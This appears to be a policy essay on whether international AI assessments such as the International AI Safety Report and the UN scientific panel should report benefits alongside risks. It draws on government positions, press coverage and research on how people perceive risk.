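Benefits and harms are easier to compare when they can be measured in the same unit. For many medical AI systems, both can be counted in deaths or cases of blindness. But a general-purpose model might save office workers an hour a week and also help somebody make sexual deepfakes of a classmate, and no natural unit covers both. Economists could convert each into money by asking how much people would pay for the hour or to prevent the deepfake. But rich people can pay more, so this method would give an hour saved in Geneva more weight than an hour saved in Nairobi. Measures such as the disability-adjusted life year avoid that problem for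 health but don't cover privacy or elections.

Researchers can measure how much faster a programmer works with AI, but they can only estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, such as terrorists using AI to cause a pandemic. If experts present such an estimate beside a measured benefit, readers may think the two are equally reliable, or may dismiss the danger because nobody has measured it. The largest claims about benefits, such as forecasts of economic growth, are also estimates.

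AI's benefits and harms often fall on different people. The latest Safety Report found that the gains go mainly to well-paid workers, while many of the harms fall on third parties.

Suppose that the 100 harms the chest pain tool prevents would all have happened in city hospitals, and that the 40 it causes all happen in rural clinics, where nobody is qualified to notice its mistakes. Releasing the tool would still prevent 60 more harms than it causes. But the rural patients would be right to object, and the best policy might be to allow the tool only in hospitals until the clinics have trained staff. The FDA does something similar when it approves some drugs only for the patients who gain most. Experts can make such policies possible by reporting the effects on each group as well as the total.

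Weighing benefits against risks is harder in an international assessment. A government can, in principle, tax the people who gain from AI and compensate those who lose, but no such arrangement exists between countries. A finding that AI is good for the world on balance would therefore be little comfort to people in a country where it had mostly caused harms such as scams.

Even if AI met all three conditions, possible catastrophes would make the weighing harder. In the worked example, a danger with a probability of 1 in 10,000 outweighed every other figure. Anyone who accepts that method without limits could justify almost any restriction by imagining a terrible enough disaster. Enthusiasts could use the same method to argue that if the model also had a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to a discovery that prevented 10 million harms, the two possibilities would appear to cancel out.

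Delaying a medical discovery by a year loses about a year of its benefits, because the discovery still helps everyone who falls ill after it arrives. The same delay may avoid an entire catastrophe, which could not be undone. This difference favours caution about irreversible harms, provided that the delay makes a catastrophe less likely. The argument weakens as the delay grows, because more people die waiting for the discovery.

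Experts who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still tell an official what the decision depends on. For the chest pain tool, they could report the 40 harms and the 30 to 300 prevented, describe the possible catastrophe separately, and add that delay is better across the whole range if it would remove more than about a 1 in 38,000 chance of catastrophe. The official would then know which disagreement matters, and that counting heart attacks more precisely would not resolve it.

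## Credibility and how readers take in risks and benefits

Officials will use findings about AI only if they trust the experts who wrote them. Readers who already know that AI is useful may suspect that experts who report only its risks are campaigning against it, and discount their warnings. Reporting the benefits too could therefore make the warnings more credible, which matters most to the experts who worry most about AI's dangers.

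The argument depends on the claims that readers find a report more credible when it covers both risks and benefits, and that they then take its warnings more seriously. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a reader can trust the report and come away reassured about the risks.

### Ireland's dissent

In 2024, Bengio and the secretariat sent a near-final version of the interim Safety Report to the Expert Advisory Panel and offered to print any remaining disagreements. The report includes only those of Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who found the general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the experts had described the future of AI as undetermined, but thought their language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He feared this would weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

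Seoighe objected more to fatalism than to the omission of benefits. A minister who thinks nothing will help has no reason to act, and a chapter on benefits such as higher crop yields would not change that. Experts could answer this complaint in a risk-only report by explaining which safeguards work. Seoighe also asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, along with regulation and human rights assessments. He did not specifically ask for an account of benefits, though experts who studied AI in education would presumably find some.

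One dissent is weak evidence that the report's tone reduced its influence. Other advisers may have agreed with Seoighe without wanting to say so in print, but nobody seems to have tested his prediction. In the same edition, Bengio wrote that discussing capabilities and risks in a balanced way had been especially important to him.

The contents pages of the two later editions list no section on differing views, and Bengio does not mention Ireland's complaint in either foreword. Some changes might still have pleased Seoighe. The 2025 edition opens with more praise for AI, and the 2026 edition adds a section on building societal resilience. Bengio ends his 2026 foreword by saying that working with the other experts has left him "hopeful". But the 2026 edition leaves human rights to other assessments, and Seoighe had called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission. Ireland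 kept supporting the project. Seoighe was still an adviser in 2025, and Ireland was among the countries that nominated advisers for 2026.

### Whether developing countries will accept a report on risks as their own

A government may also ignore a report because it had no say in the report's purpose. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that governments grant legitimacy to institutions they see as responsive to their priorities and representative of different national circumstances. Scientific credibility has other sources, including rigorous methods and the freedom to publish evidence that governments dislike. Oweke thinks a scientific panel needs both legitimacy and credibility, because too much government involvement can damage its credibility and complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to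 governments.

If benefits are a priority for developing countries, as they have said, Oweke's view lends some support to the idea that a panel must report benefits to be legitimate, though he does not claim this himself. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the speeches governments made on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the UN panel. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that well-governed AI could improve public services, widen access to health and education, and speed up sustainable development. China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue. Iran wanted developing countries to benefit from impartial scientific guidance.

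But much of what these governments want is a share in AI, and experts can cover the lack of a share as a risk. Bengio told a press briefing on 1 July that member states had asked many questions in June about the AI divide, the concentration of power and national sovereignty, according to a United Nations transcript. Restoring the Safety Report's old section on the global divide in AI research might win as much support in Nairobi as adding a chapter on benefits.

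Several developing countries have backed the Safety Report despite its focus on risks. Bengio and colleagues list Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among those that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, contributed a foreword in which he ties AI safety in the global South to inclusion and calls fair access to computing power and data essential. He does not complain that benefits are missing. But India was about to host the summit at which the British government planned to showcase the report, so he had a reason to be polite. Nominating an adviser also takes a government little effort, and most developing countries did not nominate one.

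Richer countries stressed other conditions for legitimacy at the February meeting. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, called scientific excellence and independence essential. The British representative asked the panel's members to publish rules for how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. One way to handle a disagreement is to print the dissent, as the Safety Report's team did in 2024. This may make a report more credible even to readers who disagree with the dissenter.

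Reporting benefits could also reduce trust in some countries. Oweke notes that four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Readers who distrust those companies could see a chapter on benefits as the companies' work, just as others could see a risk-only report as the work of campaigners.

### Support from governments

The United States is an important test because so many leading AI developers are American. The US government supplied an adviser for the Safety Report's earlier editions and gave feedback on drafts of the 2026 edition. When that edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the government had declined to back the final version, a decision the government did not explain.

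A more balanced report might not have kept American support, since the United States also opposed the UN panel, whose mandate includes opportunities. It asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the other vote against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

AP (2026) reports that Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She objected to the "non-transparent" selection of its members and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, which is the closest she came to complaining that the panel would be too negative about AI. If this was a concern, it remained even though the panel's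 mandate includes the word "opportunities".

American opposition also began before the panel had any members. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, the United States strongly opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance. A government with that policy was unlikely to support an international assessment, whatever the assessment said about benefits.

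The other votes are no easier to interpret. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the UN panel, but many of them also nominated advisers for the Safety Report, so its focus on risks did not deter them. Far more governments support the UN panel, but that may have nothing to do with benefits. The panel needed a vote in a body with 193 members, whereas the Safety Report grew out of a summit.

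Governments' attention can quickly shift to other disputes, as a later vote shows. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected, and that the vote revealed divisions over the UN's role. Russia proposed the draft, which concerned support for the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The European Union had welcomed the panel in February, and the panel had since published a report on both opportunities and risks. The draft's sponsor probably mattered more to many governments than what the panel had written about benefits.

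### Press coverage

Most people, and probably many ministers, learn about a scientific assessment from the news. If including benefits made a report look balanced, coverage of the UN panel's report should show it.

The panel's publicity made balanced coverage less likely. On its web page for the preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its "central warning" is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. At the launch, Maria Ressa gave reporters three headlines: "pace is not slowing, the power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed". She also said the opportunities were real and named science, education, healthcare and agriculture, but she gave no example of a measured benefit. Of the ten reporters who asked questions, three asked about countries that risk missing out on AI, and none asked about a particular use that had helped people.

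The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, began its story with the panel's warning that AI was progressing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could regulate it. It quoted the panel on "enormous" potential benefits and Bengio on "great benefits if we act wisely", but no finding about a benefit. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, published an agency story that opened with potential benefits and risks together, but the details that followed were almost all about risks, apart from the growth in the number of users. The technology site Engadget put the problem for policymakers in its headline, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026), and placed the panel's view that AI is "neither inherently good nor bad" under it.

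These stories did not mention that AI screening had saved people's sight in India. Including benefits in a report evidently does not ensure that the public hears about them, especially if the experts lead with risks when they speak to journalists. But the coverage might have been even more negative if the panel had reported only risks, and officials who read the report itself would have found the benefits. Coverage of a safety report can also convey optimism, as when China Daily's story on the 2026 Safety Report quoted Bengio's remark about being hopeful.

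Ressa told reporters that the findings were "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on them and the most contested claims needed the most evidence. This is a fair reason to take the panel's warnings seriously. She did not mention that, by the same reasoning, its findings about benefits should also be cautious. She also said that the future was not yet written and that there was still time to act, which required no evidence about benefits. This answered Seoighe's complaint of two years earlier, whether or not Ressa knew of it.

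### How information about benefits changes perceived risk

The more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they generally think it is. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found this pattern when they asked people to rate various technologies and activities for *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (1994). The pattern was linked to whether people felt favourably about the technology or activity overall. Actual risks and benefits often go together, since people tend to put up with a dangerous technology only if it is useful.

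That study could not show that learning about a benefit changes how people see a risk, because people who like nuclear power, for instance, may have heard different facts about both its risks and its benefits than people who dislike it. Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and a fourth colleague tested this directly in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). Students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short text that described either the benefits or the risks of a technology as high or low, and rated it again. Although each text covered only one of the two, ratings of the other tended to change as well. Students who read that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks lower, and those who read that the risks were high tended to rate the benefits lower.

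The psychologists attribute this to the affect heuristic, their term for consulting a general feeling about the technology. Good news improves that feeling, which makes the technology seem safer. In a separate experiment, the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit was stronger when students had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on a feeling instead of working through the facts.

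In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the study of the three technologies with more participants. They calculated the original correlation between changes in perceived risk and perceived benefit as −0.74, but there were so few data points that it could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.92 to −0.30. They again found a strong negative relationship, except that telling people a technology had low benefits did not make it seem riskier.

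A report that covers both AI's benefits and its risks could therefore mislead readers about the risks. Suppose a minister reads that AI screening prevents blindness, feels better about AI, and then judges an AI-enabled cyberattack to be less likely, even though the screening results are not evidence about cyberattacks. Experts who want ministers to judge the danger accurately have a reason to leave the benefits out, or at least to report them separately.

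But the effect also works in the other direction, so a risk-only report isn't neutral about benefits. A minister who reads two hundred pages about fraud, manipulation and biological weapons may conclude that AI is less useful than it is, without seeing any evidence about its uses. Even if the experts left benefits out to avoid judging them, they may still have changed what readers believe about those benefits.

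Which mistake is worse depends partly on what the reader already believed. Someone who has heard mostly from companies selling AI may need a report on risks as a correction, while a reader who has heard mostly about disasters may need to hear about the benefits.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Whichever headlines they read, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

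This is modest evidence against the fear that each new subject in a report pushes another out of readers' minds. But Hoes and Gilardi tested whether one kind of danger distracts from another. Two dangers can both feel bad, so the affect heuristic gives no reason to expect concern about one to reduce concern about the other. Findings about benefits may reduce that concern. A more direct test would give people the same warnings with and without findings about benefits, and measure how seriously they took the warnings.

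### Drug facts boxes

The results were more encouraging when researchers gave people figures for benefits and harms together. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed a "drug facts box", a one-page table that shows how often good and bad outcomes occur with and without a drug. They tested it on American adults aged 35 to 70 in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009).

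They ran two randomised trials, one about two heartburn drugs (completed by 231 people) and one about two drugs that help prevent heart attacks and strokes (completed by 219). Everyone received real advertisements for the drugs. In the control groups, the advertisements came with their usual page of small print, which concentrates on side effects and warnings. In the other groups, a facts box replaced the small print.

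| What participants knew or chose | With the small print | With the facts box |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was a lot more effective | 8% | 70% |
| Knew that the two heartburn drugs had similar side effects | 38% | 80% |
| Would choose the more effective heartburn drug | 31% | 68% |
| Could say how much a statin, one of the preventive drugs, reduced risk | 9% | 72% |

The control groups had an enthusiastic advertisement and a long list of possible harms, and most people in them misjudged the drugs. Most of the statin control group overestimated the benefit, and 65% did so by a factor of ten or more, so giving people figures for the benefit made the drug look less impressive. A minister who hears about AI's benefits from companies and about its dangers from a risk-only report is in a similar position, and a report that described the benefits accurately might likewise make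 AI look less impressive.

Schwartz and her colleagues also left the decision to the reader. They did not combine benefits and harms into a score or recommend a drug, so a box is close to a parallel account. People could still make a better choice because the two heartburn drugs treated the same problem and had similar side effects but differed in how well they worked.

Few decisions about AI are as simple as choosing between drugs. Experts could fill in such a box for the imaginary chest pain tool, but they could hardly do so for a general-purpose model. The participants' choices were also hypothetical, so the trials are better evidence of what people understood than of what they would do at a pharmacy.

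The main difference between the facts box and the texts about nuclear power may be that the box gave figures. Students who read that a technology's benefits were high had to guess its risks, and they relied partly on their general feeling about the technology. People with a facts box had figures for both, so they did not have to guess. If this explanation is right, experts should worry most about vague praise. A sentence saying that AI offers enormous benefits could make readers feel better about AI without giving them useful information, and both international reports open with sentences like this.

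### Trust, persuasion and the readers who decide

A report can become more credible and less persuasive at the same time. In *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence* (2022), John Kerr and colleagues gave British participants either a persuasive message or a balanced one that covered benefits, risks and uncertainties. Participants found the two messages about equally trustworthy in an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, but trusted the balanced one more in an experiment on nuclear power. In both experiments, people who started out negative or neutral about the subject were the ones who found the balanced message more trustworthy.

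This supports the claim that a one-sided report loses credibility with the readers it most needs to convince. For a report on AI's dangers, those are the officials who think the dangers are exaggerated. But people who read the persuasive message about nuclear power supported it more strongly afterwards, even though they trusted the message less. A campaigner might accept losing some trust to gain support, but experts who have promised not to prescribe policy should not.

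Officials may also read differently from the people in these experiments. Participants read a few paragraphs about a subject they may never think about again, while an official can spend weeks on a decision, ask colleagues to check a claim, and hear from companies and campaigners who disagree. A finance ministry that already has its own productivity figures will not need a safety report to learn that AI is useful, and reading a sentence about AI's benefits may not change its view of cyberattacks.

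Expertise does not remove the affect heuristic, however. Slovic and colleagues surveyed members of a British society of toxicologists and found that the toxicologists, too, tended to judge chemicals they thought beneficial as less risky. The strength of this tendency was related to how they felt about the chemicals. Officials also have political commitments that most study participants lack. A minister who has just announced a national AI strategy may welcome an assessment's findings on benefits and skip the rest.

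Ministers are also often short of time, and students in Finucane's experiment relied more on their general feeling when they were under time pressure. An adviser who reads the whole report can probably judge the benefits of a screening programme separately from the risk of a cyberattack, but a minister may not if he or she reads only three pages between meetings. Experts could help by stating in the summary which system produced each benefit and which poses each risk, with figures for both where good ones exist.
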